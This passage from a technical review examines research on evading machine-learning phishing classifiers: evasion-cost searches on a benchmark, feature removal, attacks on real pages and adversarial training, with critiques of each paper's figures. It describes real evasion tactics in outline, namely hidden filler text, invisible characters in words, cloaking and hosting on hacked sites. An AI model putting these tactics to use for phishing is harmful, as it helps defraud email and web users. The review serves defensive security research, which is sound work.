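| Links from −1 to 0 | 1 | 0.3 | Phishing |
| Links from −1 to +1 | 2 | −1.3 | Legitimate |
| Links from −1 to 0, certificate from 0 to +1 | 2 | −1.5 | Legitimate |
| Domain age from −1 to +1 | 8 | 1.3 | Phishing (the search stops before testing it) |

The minimal evasion cost is 2. The search has already tested every version with a lower cost, none of which evades the classifier, and further edits never reduce the total. Two sequences of edits have this cost, and the search returns whichever it reaches first.

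Thirty features with three values each allow up to 3³⁰ combinations, or about 200 trillion. The search rarely has to test more than a small fraction of them, and its median running time was 0.3 seconds per page.

### Results with all thirty features

Allagan and colleagues trained four classifiers on three quarters of the benchmark: logistic regression, a random forest, and two kinds of boosted trees, in which each new decision tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. They then drew 300 phishing pages at random from those in the remaining quarter that all four classifiers detected.

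| Classifier | Accuracy | Detection rate, unmodified pages | Median evasion cost | Range for the middle half of pages | Share of edits on the top three features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.7% | 90.0% | 2 | 1 to 2 | 96% |
| Random forest | 95.0% | 91.3% | 2 | 2 to 3 | 84% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 95.3% | 93.2% | 2 | 2 to 2 | 89% |
| XGBoost | 96.5% | 95.3% | 2 | 2 to 3 | 82% |

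XGBoost makes fewer than half as many errors as logistic regression on unmodified pages, but the two have the same median evasion cost. All 300 pages evaded every classifier within the budget of 18.

Most pages evade detection well before that point. The evasion survival rate, *S*(*B*), is the share of detected pages that no set of edits costing *B* or less can get classified as legitimate. Allagan and colleagues report it for three of the classifiers. At a cost of 2, between 22% and 28% of pages survived, and at a cost of 4, only 2% to 3% did. Two complete surface edits, which together cost 4, are therefore enough to evade detection on at least 97% of the pages that these classifiers had caught.

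The edits also involve very few features. For the gradient-boosted trees, the three most-edited features are where the page's links point (URL_of_Anchor in the benchmark), the certificate (SSLfinal_State), and where the page's form sends what the visitor types (SFH). Logistic regression depends even more heavily on a single feature, which was the first one edited in 85% of its easiest evasions.

### Changing the costs and limiting the queries

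Allagan and colleagues chose the costs themselves, so they tested how much that choice affected the results. When they multiplied all surface costs by two, three and four, the median for the gradient-boosted trees rose from 2 to 4, 6 and 8. Halving or doubling the infrastructure costs left it at 2. The strict schedule also left the median unchanged for all four classifiers, because the lowest-cost evasions hardly ever used infrastructure features.

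The test with quadrupled surface costs is more informative than the paper suggests. In that test, a surface edit costs the same as the matching infrastructure edit and more than an intermediate one, so the phisher no longer saves anything by editing links, certificates and forms. Yet 82% of the edits still fell on them, largely because the classifier gives these features so much weight. Allagan and colleagues conclude that the economics of features governs robustness. They are right about the size of the evasion cost, but which features are attacked depends at least as much on ordinary training, which puts weight on whatever predicts best.

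They also replaced the exact search with a greedy one, which commits to one edit at a time and was limited to 50, 100 or 500 verdicts from the classifier. Survival at a cost of 2 rose by at most eight percentage points, and most of that increase disappeared as the limit was raised. Limiting verdicts is therefore a weak defence if the phisher can still get a few dozen. The experiment doesn't cover a phisher who gets no verdicts at all, which is a very different situation.

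### How far to trust the figure

Allagan and colleagues probably underestimate how hard the certificate edit is. They treat the certificate as a surface feature because a phisher can install a free one within a day. But under the benchmark's coding rules, this feature reaches +1 only if the issuer is trusted and the certificate is more than a year old, so a new one fails. The error matters little when a classifier uses all 30 features. When Allagan and colleagues moved the certificate to the intermediate group, the median for the gradient-boosted trees stayed at 2 because other surface edits could take its place. The error matters much more for classifiers with fewer features, where the certificate may be the only easy edit left.

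The published search procedure also allows any feature to stop at 0, including domain age, which is only ever −1 or +1 in the benchmark. Most of the edits are to three features that can be 0 in the benchmark, so this probably changes few results.

The paper's "feature robustness index" is hard to reconcile with its other summary figures. When every page is evadable, the index should equal the average evasion cost divided by 18. For the gradient-boosted trees the index is 0.076, which implies an average cost of about 1.4. But at least three quarters of the pages have an evasion cost of 2 or more, and none can have a cost below 1, so the average must be at least 1.75. The medians and survival rates do not depend on the index.

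More broadly, the benchmark is old, and the sample is small and comes from a single split of the data. Allagan and colleagues did confirm that the median was also 2 across all the pages each classifier had detected, not just the 300. None of the four classifiers had adversarial training, so the experiment cannot show whether it would have made evasion harder. The benchmark contains only coded values, so nobody built the altered pages.

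### Attacks with real pages

In *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (2016), Liang, Su and colleagues had already attacked a deployed classifier with working pages. They studied Chrome's phishing filter, which runs on the user's own computer, so anyone can reverse-engineer a copy. It was a logistic regression with 2,130 scoring rules, a local version of the classifier that Whittaker and colleagues had described. Google had stored the features in scrambled form, but the researchers fully recovered 84.8% of the rules. They then took 100 recent phishing pages from PhishTank and got all of them past the filter, either by adding features it treated as signs of legitimacy or by removing ones it treated as suspicious.

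Some of those edits could have spoiled a page's appearance or stopped it from working. In *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers*, Lei, Chen and colleagues (2020) used only edits that left appearance and function unchanged, and still evaded Google's filter every time, in under a second per page on average. They succeeded even without knowing any of the filter's rules, as long as they could see its score after each attempt. Up to 81.25% of their attacks also worked on Bitdefender TrafficLight, a commercial browser extension whose design they did not know. But the altered pages kept much of their original structure, and a program that compared them with recently detected phishing pages caught all 915 that the researchers tested.

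Google later added a second classifier to Chrome, a neural network that examines a small screenshot of the page. Miao, Feng and colleagues report in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* (2023) that the 2016 technique still worked against the logistic regression. Their own attack evaded the image classifier on all 135 phishing pages it had previously detected, though simple defences caught most of them again.

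Attacks do much worse when the attacker has fewer options. Gressel, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance Guided Attack, a Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack for Tabular Datasets*, ranked features by importance and shifted the top ones towards the average values of legitimate pages. The attacker needs those averages but no access to the model. When the researchers changed feature values directly, they removed 94% of detections on average across several datasets and models. They then built real pages, allowing themselves only to add invisible HTML, and ran the feature extractor again. The average success rate fell to 13%. (The paper's introduction gives 52%, but its abstract and its table of results both give 13%.)

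The change was especially large for logistic regression, which lost all its detections when the researchers edited feature values but only 1.4% of them when they built pages. Any result based on edited feature values, including the evasion figures above, may therefore overstate how easily a real page can evade detection. But Gressel and colleagues also barred the attacker from removing anything or changing the address, and real phishers can do both.

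*SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022), the earlier version of Yuan and colleagues' study, found that low-effort, realistic changes to pages lowered detection by only 3% to 10%, and that the most realistic changes had no effect on some detectors. Evasion was near-total in the other experiments, largely because the attacker in *SpacePhish* gets no feedback, while one who can see verdicts or scores can keep editing a page until it evades detection.

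### What phishers do

Much of the research literature assumes the attacker has an even more powerful tool, the gradient, which shows how strongly the classifier's output responds to each input and so which change will affect it most. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for real attacks that used gradients in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found none. They then asked a security company for data from its commercial phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector had flagged some 9,000 pages as uncertain and passed them to human experts. The great majority of these pages simply looked unlike anything in the training data.

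The researchers closely examined a small set of the others and found tricks that were decades old. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), which reuses 100 of these pages, gives some of the counts: 20 pages used cropping, 13 had no visual logo, eight had patterned backgrounds and three used masking. Two researchers inferred these tactics from the pages, and nobody can confirm that the phishers intended them as evasion, since a page may lack a logo because its maker was careless.

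Another weakness is that the sample contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A highly successful attack would have produced a page that the detector classified as legitimate with high confidence, and the experts would never have seen it. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that attackers may be using gradients and that "we cannot prove it (yet)". In a neighbouring field, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites the same group for the point that no one has concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade network monitoring.

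People who know phishing pages well can evade classifiers using only their expertise. In a 2021 contest, entrants had to get 10 phishing pages past seven classifiers without changing how the pages looked in a browser. According to CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track*, a full solution needed at least 70 queries, one for each pairing of page and classifier, and the number of queries decided ties. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and Apruzzese and colleagues report that both relied only on their expertise. The third-placed team was the first to submit and the winners were the last. The winners' method used fewer queries but took longer, and a phisher whose page will last a day may well prefer the quicker one.

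In recent campaigns, large numbers of phishers have added material to their messages, which Allagan and colleagues' attacker is not allowed to do. These campaigns target email filters, which judge messages instead of web pages but often work in a similar way. Barracuda (2026), an email security company, describes one method in *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters*. The company had detected more than a million messages of this kind since April. They promise gift cards or expiring reward points, and contain harmless text that the recipient cannot see, such as stories about puppies or notes on a project. If four of a message's 20 visible words are suspicious, adding 400 hidden words reduces their share from 20% to about 1%. Language models let phishers generate different filler for every message for free.

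Microsoft (2026) observed a campaign that hid much less. The senders of business-loan offers put an invisible character inside words such as "funding", so that the word looked normal to a reader but no longer matched what a filter had learned. Microsoft's detection rule for these characters matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. Weekday volumes later reached 2.37 million, and heavy use continued until mid-May.

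Both companies count only messages that their systems noticed, so their totals measure how popular the methods are, not how often they succeed. Microsoft's one figure on success is that its filters flagged over 99% of the messages through layers that did not depend on spotting the invisible characters. Those layers included sender and domain reputation, which is hard for attackers to change, but also ordinary text classifiers and checks for impersonated brands. Microsoft does not report how much each contributed.

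The trick can also make the message easier to detect. Hardly any legitimate email contains these characters, apart from messages with the flag emojis of England, Scotland or Wales, so Microsoft recommends treating them as a strong warning sign. Hidden text is a less reliable sign, but Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle* reports, from over a year of data, that it is far more common in spam and malicious email than in legitimate messages. An attacker who adds material to offset one suspicious feature may therefore create another. The new feature helps the defender only if the classifier measures it, and the UCI benchmark uses a fixed list of 30 features.

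The ban on additions may matter less for the benchmark than it first appears, because several of the benchmark's features are percentages. For example, a phisher can lower the share of links that lead to other domains by removing external links or by adding internal ones. Both changes move the feature from −1 towards +1, which Allagan and colleagues allow.

Two other methods are harder to fit into their model. One is cloaking, in which a page shows its phishing content to likely victims and something harmless to security scanners. *CrawlPhish*, a large study of cloaking by code that runs in the visitor's browser, found that the share of phishing sites using it rose from 23.32% to 33.70% during data collection. Cloaking can change all the features that the extractor reads from the page at once, and the effort required doesn't depend on how many there are. It does not affect domain age or visitor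 rank, which the extractor looks up elsewhere.

The other method is to use someone else's reputation. The loan campaign sent its messages through ActiveCampaign, an established marketing service, and part of the gift-card campaign came from legitimate websites that the attackers had broken into. A phishing page on a hacked website has an old domain, and often a fair number of visitors, as soon as it goes online. In the cost table, moving those two features from −1 to +1 is rated at 16 units and takes weeks or months. That estimate is reasonable for a phisher who starts with a new domain, but much too high for one who already has access to an old one.

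## Does removing easily edited features keep detection rates up?

Changing a page's links can't fool a classifier that ignores where they point. Removing easily edited features is therefore a sound defence against edits to those features, and the experiments confirm this. But the remaining features must be hard to edit and must also separate phishing pages from legitimate ones. In the published experiments, they usually fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

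### Eight features, one of them cheap

Allagan and colleagues repeated their search for the minimal evasion cost on smaller sets of the benchmark's features. One set, RA-8, has eight features, mostly infrastructure features, but includes the certificate (SSLfinal_State), which they count as a surface feature. Another, VA-7b, has seven surface features. The table gives the range across the same four kinds of classifier as before. Under strict costs, the phisher cannot move any infrastructure feature to +1.

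| Features | Accuracy | Median evasion cost | Unevadable pages, normal costs | Unevadable pages, strict costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 92.7% to 96.5% | 2 | None | None |
| RA-8 | 86.9% to 90.4% | 2 | None | None for logistic regression, 17% to 19% for the tree ensembles |
| VA-7b | 86.2% to 87.1% | 1 | None | Not reported |

Reducing the features from 30 to eight lowered each classifier's accuracy by about five or six percentage points and did not change the median evasion cost. The phisher could still edit the one easily edited feature that remained, the certificate. At normal costs, at least 97% of the lowest-cost evasions of RA-8 began with that edit.

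The loss of accuracy is more serious than it looks, because phishing pages are rare. Allagan and colleagues do not report missed phishing pages and false alarms separately for the smaller sets. If the error rate were the same for phishing and legitimate pages, a classifier with 90% accuracy would wrongly flag 10% of legitimate pages. In Google's 2009 data, where about 1% of pages were phishing, that would mean eleven false alarms for every phishing page correctly detected.

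RA-8 did better under strict costs, which forbid the high-cost edits, at least with the random forest and the two kinds of boosted trees. For 17% to 19% of the pages that these classifiers had detected, the search found no evasion within the budget of 18. The certificate feature on these pages was already at +1, so the phisher could not improve it, and the classifier had flagged them because of the other seven features. For the remaining pages, the median cost of evasion was still 2.

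Even under strict costs, every page could be altered to evade logistic regression. Allagan and colleagues attribute this to other low-cost routes but do not identify them. One possible route is changing infrastructure features to 0, which is still allowed at a cost of 4. Logistic regression uses a weighted sum, so moving a feature from −1 to 0 removes its whole contribution. A decision tree only checks which side of a threshold the value falls on, so the same move may have no effect. Domain age is never 0 in the benchmark, so some of these evasions may not correspond to any real page.

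### The missing experiment

Every feature set in the paper contains at least one feature with an edit cost of only 1 or 2. Allagan and colleagues recommend basing detection on features with high edit costs, but they report no results for a classifier that uses only those. That experiment would be easy to run by training a classifier on the other seven features of RA-8 and reporting its detection rate and false positive rate. It would not require a search for evasions, because a phisher who cannot change any of the features cannot lower the detection rate. The accuracy would probably be well below 90%, since the attacks on RA-8 suggest that its classifiers depend heavily on the certificate.

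In the nearest substitute test, Allagan and colleagues moved the certificate to the intermediate group, which left RA-8 with no surface features. The median cost of evading the gradient-boosted trees rose from 2 to 3. A half-step in the intermediate group has a cost of 3, so one half-step was still enough to evade detection on at least half the pages. Even so, this is a real gain, because on the paper's time scale an intermediate edit can take longer than most campaigns last.

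It is doubtful that the certificate belongs among the easily edited features, because the benchmark's coding rules give +1 only to certificates more than a year old. The free Let's Encrypt certificates that Allagan and colleagues have in mind expire after about three months. A phisher could move the feature from −1 to 0 by using an untrusted issuer, but browsers would then show visitors a full-page warning. Without the original pages, nobody can check whether the benchmark's makers applied their rule as written. If they did, the edit behind nearly every evasion of RA-8 is either impossible for a new site or self-defeating. If they instead accepted any trusted certificate, the feature is as easy to edit as the paper assumes.

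Allagan and colleagues also present a theorem that, in their reading, puts a ceiling on what any classifier can achieve with a given set of features. Let *c* be the cost of the cheapest available edit, and let α be the share of detected pages that can evade the classifier through one edit at that cost. Then

Pr(minimal evasion cost ≤ *c*) ≥ α

If α is at least one half, the median evasion cost cannot exceed *c*. This follows almost directly from the definitions, and α depends on the classifier as well as on the features. A classifier could take the certificate as an input, give it no weight, and lose no pages to certificate edits. At normal costs, the measured α was 0.31 with all 30 features, 0.28 with RA-8 and 0.62 with VA-7b, so the theorem determines the median only for VA-7b. For the other two sets the median was 2, twice the cost of the cheapest edit. The low evasion costs were measured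 on four classifiers with ordinary training, and they do not rule out a better classifier.

### Removing the URL or the HTML

Yuan and colleagues tested feature removal on real pages. Their extractor computes 57 features, 35 from the page's address and domain, such as URL length and domain age, and 22 from the HTML. They trained detectors on the URL features alone, the HTML features alone, and both together, using logistic regression, a random forest and a convolutional neural network. They did this for two collections of pages, which made 18 detectors, and repeated the procedure on 50 random splits of each collection.

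The URL group mixes infrastructure features, such as domain age, DNS records and page rank, with surface features, such as hyphens and suspicious words, which a phisher can change by choosing another address. The reasoning behind the HTML-only detectors was that phishers often manipulate URLs, so a detector that ignores URLs might be more robust.

When nobody attacks, how much the detection rate falls after removing features depends on the data. On the DeltaPhish collection of 5,511 legitimate and 1,012 phishing pages, the random forest detected 97% of phishing pages with all the features, 94% with only the HTML features and 45% with only the URL features. Corona and colleagues built DeltaPhish from phishing pages on hacked websites. The last figure is probably low because those pages have the established domains of the sites that host them.

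The HTML-only detector's detection rate was only slightly lower than the combined detector's, at 94% compared with 97%, but its false positive rate was 0.6% rather than 0.1%. If 1% of pages were phishing, about 61% of the HTML-only detector's alarms would be correct, compared with about 91% of the combined detector's.

On the other collection, a balanced sample of 4,000 pages that Yuan and colleagues call Zenodo, the random forest detected 98% of phishing pages at a false positive rate of 0.7%, whether it used all the features or only the URL features. With only the HTML features, it detected 93% at a false positive rate of 2.5%.

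### Attacks on kept and removed features

Yuan and colleagues used 12 main attacks, in four families of three. Each family had one attack on the URL features, one on the HTML features, and one on both. In the family that was easiest to carry out, the attacker had guessed two of the features and changed the page without any feedback. In the second, the attacker also knew the extractor's thresholds, and in the other two, the attacker had access to the detector's internals. The researchers later added dozens of edits, the most damaging of which put a large block of hidden content into the page.

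The table gives the random forest's results for the family of attacks that takes the least effort and for the hidden block. The attacks used 100 phishing pages that the best detector had caught, so the detection rates without an attack differ slightly from those above.

| Data and features | False positive rate | No attack | URL edit | HTML edit | Both edits | Hidden block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
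| DeltaPhish, all | 0.1% | 95% | 90% | 92% | 77% | 4% |
| DeltaPhish, HTML only | 0.6% | 95% | 95% | 84% | 84% | 0% |
| DeltaPhish, URL only | 0.3% | 56% | 84% | 56% | 84% | 56% |
| Zenodo, all | 0.7% | 97% | 98% | 94% | 94% | 96% |
| Zenodo, HTML only | 2.5% | 90% | 90% | 88% | 88% | 3% |
| Zenodo, URL only | 0.7% | 96% | 100% | 96% | 100% | 98% |

Removing features protected the detectors against edits to those features. No HTML edit reduced the detection rate of a URL-only forest, and the URL edit in the table, a shortened link, did not affect the HTML-only forests. The shortened link raised the detection rates of the URL-only detectors, because it is itself a suspicious feature. On DeltaPhish, the rate rose from 56% to 84%.

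The overall benefit was much less consistent. When the attacker made both easy edits on DeltaPhish, the HTML-only forest detected 84% of the pages and the combined forest 77%, so removing the URL features helped. Neither forest was useful against the hidden block. On Zenodo, removing the URL features greatly reduced detection of pages with the hidden block. The combined forest still detected 96% of them because the URL features were enough to identify them, but the HTML-only forest, which was meant to be more robust, detected 3%.

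Yuan and colleagues report a drop of 3% to 10% for realistic attacks. That fits the HTML-only forests under the HTML edit, but other detectors lost far more. Under both easy edits, the detection rate of logistic regression with all the features fell from 86% to 36% on DeltaPhish and from 98% to 32% on Zenodo.

The paper's abstract describes some detectors as immune to the most realistic attacks, based on a statistical test of the combined random forest on Zenodo (*p* = 0.22). The average detection rates of the forest and the neural network both fell from 97% to 94%, but Yuan and colleagues count only the network as affected (*p* = 0.002), because its results varied less between repetitions. The forest's results varied so much that its three-point drop could be chance, which isn't enough to show that it is immune.

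Knowing more did not always help the attacker. Against the combined forest on DeltaPhish, the attacker who knew the extractor's thresholds reduced detection to 92%, while the one who had to guess them reduced it to 77%. The better-informed attacker probably stopped once the targeted feature crossed its threshold, and so changed fewer other features.

### One edit is enough

Yuan and colleagues also highlight that changing both the web page and the detector's preprocessing can reduce detection from 95% to zero. Their full results show that changing the page was enough. The hidden block alone reduced the HTML-only forest's detection rate on DeltaPhish from 95% to 0%, and adding long visible text at the preprocessing stage left it at 0%. A phisher can add the hidden block without breaking into any system.

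A phisher would still have to know which edit to choose. In the DeltaPhish results, only two of the 22 other single HTML edits pushed the combined forest's detection rate below 85%. Several raised it, in two cases to 100%. A phisher who picks one of these edits blindly will probably gain little, but one who can test edits will find the hidden block quickly.

The best choice also varies between detectors. One edit hides the page's code from the extractor, so many HTML features take the values of an almost empty page. After this edit, all three HTML-only detectors trained on DeltaPhish flagged every attacked page, while all three trained on Zenodo flagged none. The detectors used the same extractor and features, so they must have learned opposite associations from the two collections. Among eight HTML classifiers from a 2022 evasion contest, hiding the code cut the average phishing score of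 two from about 0.9 to 0.02 and that of two others to about 0.5, but slightly raised the scores of the remaining four.

### Features that depend on each other

Deleting a group of features does not always remove the information behind it. On Zenodo, each of six small changes to the page's address reduced the HTML-only neural network's detection rate from 86% to about 50%, and the HTML-only random forest's from 90% to about 74%. Yuan and colleagues explain that some HTML features compare the page with its address, such as whether the page's title contains the brand name in the URL. The extractor also needs the page's own domain to count links as internal or external. A developer who wants a detector to ignore URLs therefore has to check how each remaining feature is computed. The same address changes had almost no effect on the HTML-only detectors trained on DeltaPhish.

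Including features that are hard to edit does not guarantee protection either. In their strongest attack on the URL group, Yuan and colleagues overwrote 27 of its 35 features with values typical of legitimate pages, but left domain age, the DNS record, page rank, registration length and the certificate unchanged. The URL-only forest's detection rate on Zenodo fell from 96% to 4% because the 27 overwritten features outweighed the ones that are hardest for a phisher to change.

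A phisher could not carry out this attack from outside, because it requires write access to the model's input. But the detector failed for the same reason as the standard classifier in the earlier worked example. A forest trained only on the features that the attack did not change would have been unaffected, though Yuan and colleagues did not train one.

### An attacker who can see the score

The easy edits in these experiments may understate how vulnerable HTML features are, because the attacker chose them without feedback from the detector. In *Raze to the Ground*, Montaruli, Demetrio and colleagues (2023) attacked the same kinds of detector on DeltaPhish but let the attacker see the detector's score after each attempt. They studied how the extractor computes each of the 22 HTML features, designed 14 new kinds of edit, and added two from the earlier study. All 16 leave the page's appearance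 and function unchanged. A search program tried them in turn and kept those that lowered the score.

To make the detectors comparable, Montaruli and colleagues set each one's cut-off so that its false positive rate was 1%.

| Detector and features | No attack | Blind HTML edit | Edits chosen by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, HTML only | 81% | 33% | 0% |
| Neural network, all | 94% | 93% | 0% |
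| Random forest, HTML only | 95% | 90% | 0% |
| Random forest, all | 97% | 96% | 0% |
| Logistic regression, HTML only | 72% | 51% | 0% |
| Logistic regression, all | 86% | 77% | 0% |

The attack needed about 30 queries per page. After 11 queries, the average detection rate was below 50% for every detector except the combined random forest, which was at 53%. The later queries adjusted the numbers of internal and external elements, which brought detection down to nearly zero.

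The combined forest is the clearest case. It lost one percentage point with a blind edit, so a developer who stopped testing there would have called it robust. Both tests used the same detector and kind of data, and differed only in the attacker's edits and feedback.

Montaruli and colleagues conclude that robustness depends mainly on the HTML features and that adding URL features brings no substantial benefit. This holds for DeltaPhish, where the URL features predict poorly, but not for Zenodo. Yuan and colleagues' strongest HTML attack on Zenodo overwrote 20 of the 22 HTML features with values typical of legitimate pages, yet the random forest that combined URL and HTML features still detected 92% of the phishing pages. On DeltaPhish, the same attack reduced the combined forest's detection rate to zero.

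Montaruli and colleagues did not test a detector that uses only URL features. Their edits don't change the URL, so they would not have lowered such a detector's detection rate, but that rate could still have been low. On DeltaPhish, the random forest in the earlier study detected only 45% of phishing pages using URL features alone.

### Robust against which attacker?

The formal definition of a robust feature assumes that the attacker finds the most damaging change allowed, but a test with a few fixed edits covers only those edits, even if it includes many pages.

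*A Lightweight Hybrid MLP-Based Framework for Real-Time Phishing URL Detection* (2026) describes a detector with 16 features, all taken from the structure of the URL. The researchers applied five kinds of simulated URL edit to a sample of 5,000 addresses. Detection stayed above 98.7%, and the largest drop was 0.54 percentage points. They infer that the detector does not depend on superficial patterns.

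That conclusion is too strong. URL structure is among the easiest things for a phisher to change, and the researchers generated their edits from fixed rules, with no attacker examining the detector's output and trying something else. The combined forest on DeltaPhish would have passed a similar test with one blind HTML edit. The researchers acknowledge that real campaigns may use more sophisticated and better coordinated evasion, and they recommend testing on live phishing data with documented evasion attempts.

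To be useful, a claim of robustness must therefore specify which features the attacker can change, how much effort those changes may take, and whether the attacker sees the classifier's verdicts or its scores. It must also include the false positive rate.

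## Can training against attacks make up for editable features?

Removing editable features usually means missing more phishing pages or raising more false alarms, so a developer might prefer to keep them and train the classifier to withstand edits. Allagan and colleagues did not test this approach, since all four of their classifiers had standard training. They conclude from their theorem about the cheapest edits that "no classifier can raise" the cost of evasion above a certain floor unless the features or their costs change, but the theorem leaves room for a classifier trained against attacks to do much better than the four they tested.

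### What the cost floor proves

In the theorem, α is the share of detected pages that evade the classifier through one edit at the lowest available cost, *c*. So at least a share α of detected pages has a minimal evasion cost of *c* or less.

The proof is that each of these pages has an evasion with cost *c*, so its minimal evasion cost is at most *c*. A corollary extends this to several classifiers. If a single lowest-cost edit is enough to evade each classifier on at least a share α of the pages, the bound holds for all of them.

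The proof does not determine how large α has to be. No evasion can have a lower cost than the lowest-cost edit, so α is the share of pages whose minimal evasion cost is *c*, and Allagan and colleagues measure it that way. Their measurements cannot confirm or refute the theorem, because both sides of the inequality are the same number.

The value of α also varies between classifiers with the same inputs. With all 30 features, at least a quarter of the pages evaded logistic regression at a cost of 1, but at most a quarter evaded each of the three tree ensembles. The single α of 0.31 that Allagan and colleagues give for this feature set therefore can't be right for all four classifiers. They list only changes to the features, the costs and the extractor as ways to escape the bound, but they should also include different training.

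The earlier example with one surface feature and three infrastructure features shows how much α can change. Suppose the evasion cost is 2 for flipping the surface feature and 8 for flipping an infrastructure feature. Flipping the surface feature is enough to evade the standard classifier on 55% of the pages it detects, so its median evasion cost is 2. A classifier with the same four inputs can instead take a majority vote of the infrastructure features and give the surface feature no weight, which makes its α zero. Its evasion cost is 8 for half of the pages it detects and 16 for the other half, but its false positive rate is 15.6%, compared with 7.2% for the standard classifier.

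A classifier can also raise the evasion cost without ignoring any feature. Suppose it uses five surface features with independent errors, each correct 90% of the time and each with a cost of 2 to flip, and flags a page when at least three of them indicate phishing. It detects 99.1% of phishing pages with a false positive rate of 0.9%. Evasion takes one edit on 7% of the detected pages, two on 33% and three on 60%. The median evasion cost is therefore 6, three times the cost of one edit, even though every feature is easy to change. Real surface features are less independent, and ordinary training tends to put most of the weight on two or three of them.

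These examples also show the limits of adversarial training. If phishers can flip every surface feature, adversarial training can at best teach the classifier to ignore those features, which amounts to removing them. It can do better than removal only if phishers can flip just a few features or change each one slightly. In the five-feature example, a phisher who can make three edits evades detection every time.

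### Adversarial training on phishing addresses

*Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested adversarial training on phishing features. Phishing detection is one of five tasks in this benchmark for neural networks that classify rows of a table. The task uses 11,430 web addresses, half of them phishing, with 63 features for each. Most features describe the address itself, such as its length or the number of times "www" appears in it. Others come from outside services, such as the site's page rank and whether Google lists it.

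The features also have to satisfy 14 rules, so that they describe a possible address. For example, the hostname cannot be longer than the whole address, and an address that contains "http" must contain a slash. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of the benchmark's attack, which turns each such rule into a penalty that is zero when the features satisfy the rule. A hostname of 24 characters in an address of 20 would have a penalty of 4. The attack tries to increase the classifier's error while bringing the total penalty down to zero. The benchmark counts an altered example that still breaks a rule as a failed attack.

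The attack has full access to the model. It combines ten steps along the gradient with a genetic search, which mutates and recombines altered examples for 100 rounds and keeps the best. The square root of the sum of the squared feature changes may not exceed 0.5. The researchers must have rescaled the features, because otherwise adding a single character to an address would exceed this limit. If each rescaled feature runs from 0 to 1, the attacker can move one feature by half its range or four features by a quarter each, but cannot flip a yes-or-no feature. The limit also does not reflect how hard each change is to make. Unless the researchers mark page rank as unchangeable, the attack can change it as freely as it can change the address length.

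Simonetto and colleagues trained five kinds of neural network, each with and without adversarial training. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for standard training and the second for adversarial training.

| Network | Detection rate, no attack | Detection rate under attack | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 93.6% → 93.9% | 8.9% → 56.7% | 5.7% → 7.9% |
| RLN | 94.4% → 95.2% | 10.8% → 56.2% | 5.5% → 8.6% |
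| VIME | 92.5% → 93.4% | 49.5% → 69.8% | 7.1% → 8.5% |
| STG | 93.3% → 94.3% | 58.0% → 90.0% | 9.5% → 21.8% |
| TabNet | 93.4% → 99.5% | 11.0% → 91.8% | 4.5% → 59.4% |

Adversarial training improved every network's detection under attack, by between 20 percentage points (VIME) and 81 points (TabNet). The features stayed the same, so this is direct evidence that training alone can make a classifier harder to evade, at least with small changes.

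### The cost in false alarms

The false positive rates in the table do not appear in the benchmark's main results. Simonetto and colleagues label their figures for unmodified examples "accuracy", but these are detection rates. The researchers attack only phishing addresses, and the figures match the recall in their appendix. All five figures rise with adversarial training, so a reader who took them for accuracy would conclude that the training does not make the classifiers worse on unmodified examples. For TabNet with adversarial training, the appendix gives a recall of 99.4% but an accuracy of 70.0%.

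The appendix also gives the precision, which is the share of alarms that are correct. When half the examples are phishing, the false positive rate follows from these two numbers:

false positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

For TabNet with adversarial training, the false positive rate is 0.994 × 0.374 / 0.626 = 0.594. The network with the most impressive result under attack therefore wrongly flags 59% of legitimate addresses. It has moved some way towards flagging every address, which would make evasion impossible.

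The results for TabTransformer, RLN and VIME are more convincing, because their false positive rates rose by only 1.4 to 3.1 percentage points while their detection rates under attack rose by 20 to 48 points. Such a small increase in false alarms is unlikely to explain all of that improvement. But the false positive rates are still far too high for a browser. If 1% of pages were phishing, as in Google's 2009 data, VIME with adversarial training would raise about nine false alarms for every correct one, and TabNet would raise 59. Google needed a false positive rate of 0.1%, and the lowest rate in the table is 45 times that.

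Part of TabNet's problem is the cut-off. The researchers tuned their networks to maximise the AUC, the probability that a network scores a random phishing address above a random legitimate one. The AUC does not depend on the cut-off, so the tuning did nothing to limit false alarms. Adversarial training lowered TabNet's AUC from 0.986 to 0.947. With an AUC of 0.947, some cut-off must give an accuracy of at least 83% on this balanced data, compared with the reported 70%. A better cut-off would remove many of the false alarms but also let more attacks through, and the benchmark doesn't show how many. A fair comparison would set every network's cut-off to give the same false positive rate before the attack, as Montaruli and colleagues did for their detectors.

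The same problem affects the benchmark's results with synthetic data. Simonetto and colleagues used six methods to create additional training examples, and combined each with standard and adversarial training. The highest detection rate under attack on the phishing task, 95.2%, came from a TabNet trained with synthetic data but without adversarial training. By the formula above, that network wrongly flags 77% of legitimate addresses. Among the benchmark's phishing networks with a false positive rate below 10%, the highest detection rate under attack is 69.8%, from VIME with adversarial training and no synthetic data.

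Synthetic data did help in some cases. Data from GOGGLE, a method that models the relationships between features, raised the adversarially trained RLN's detection rate under attack from 56.2% to 66.1%. The false positive rate stayed at 8.6%, so the gain did not come from raising more false alarms.

Simonetto and colleagues also report that, after adversarial training, networks that do better on unmodified examples tend to do better under attack. On the phishing task, the correlation is 0.70, compared with 0.19 after standard training. But both measurements are detection rates, and a network that flags more examples as phishing, including legitimate ones, scores higher on both, so the correlation is weak evidence that more accurate networks are more robust.

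Another limitation is that the benchmark attacks only neural networks. Allagan and colleagues also tested XGBoost, a boosted-tree method. Its AUC of 0.993 on the unmodified phishing data was higher than that of any of the five networks. Developers have good reason to choose it, but these experiments don't show how adversarial training would affect it.

### Larger changes

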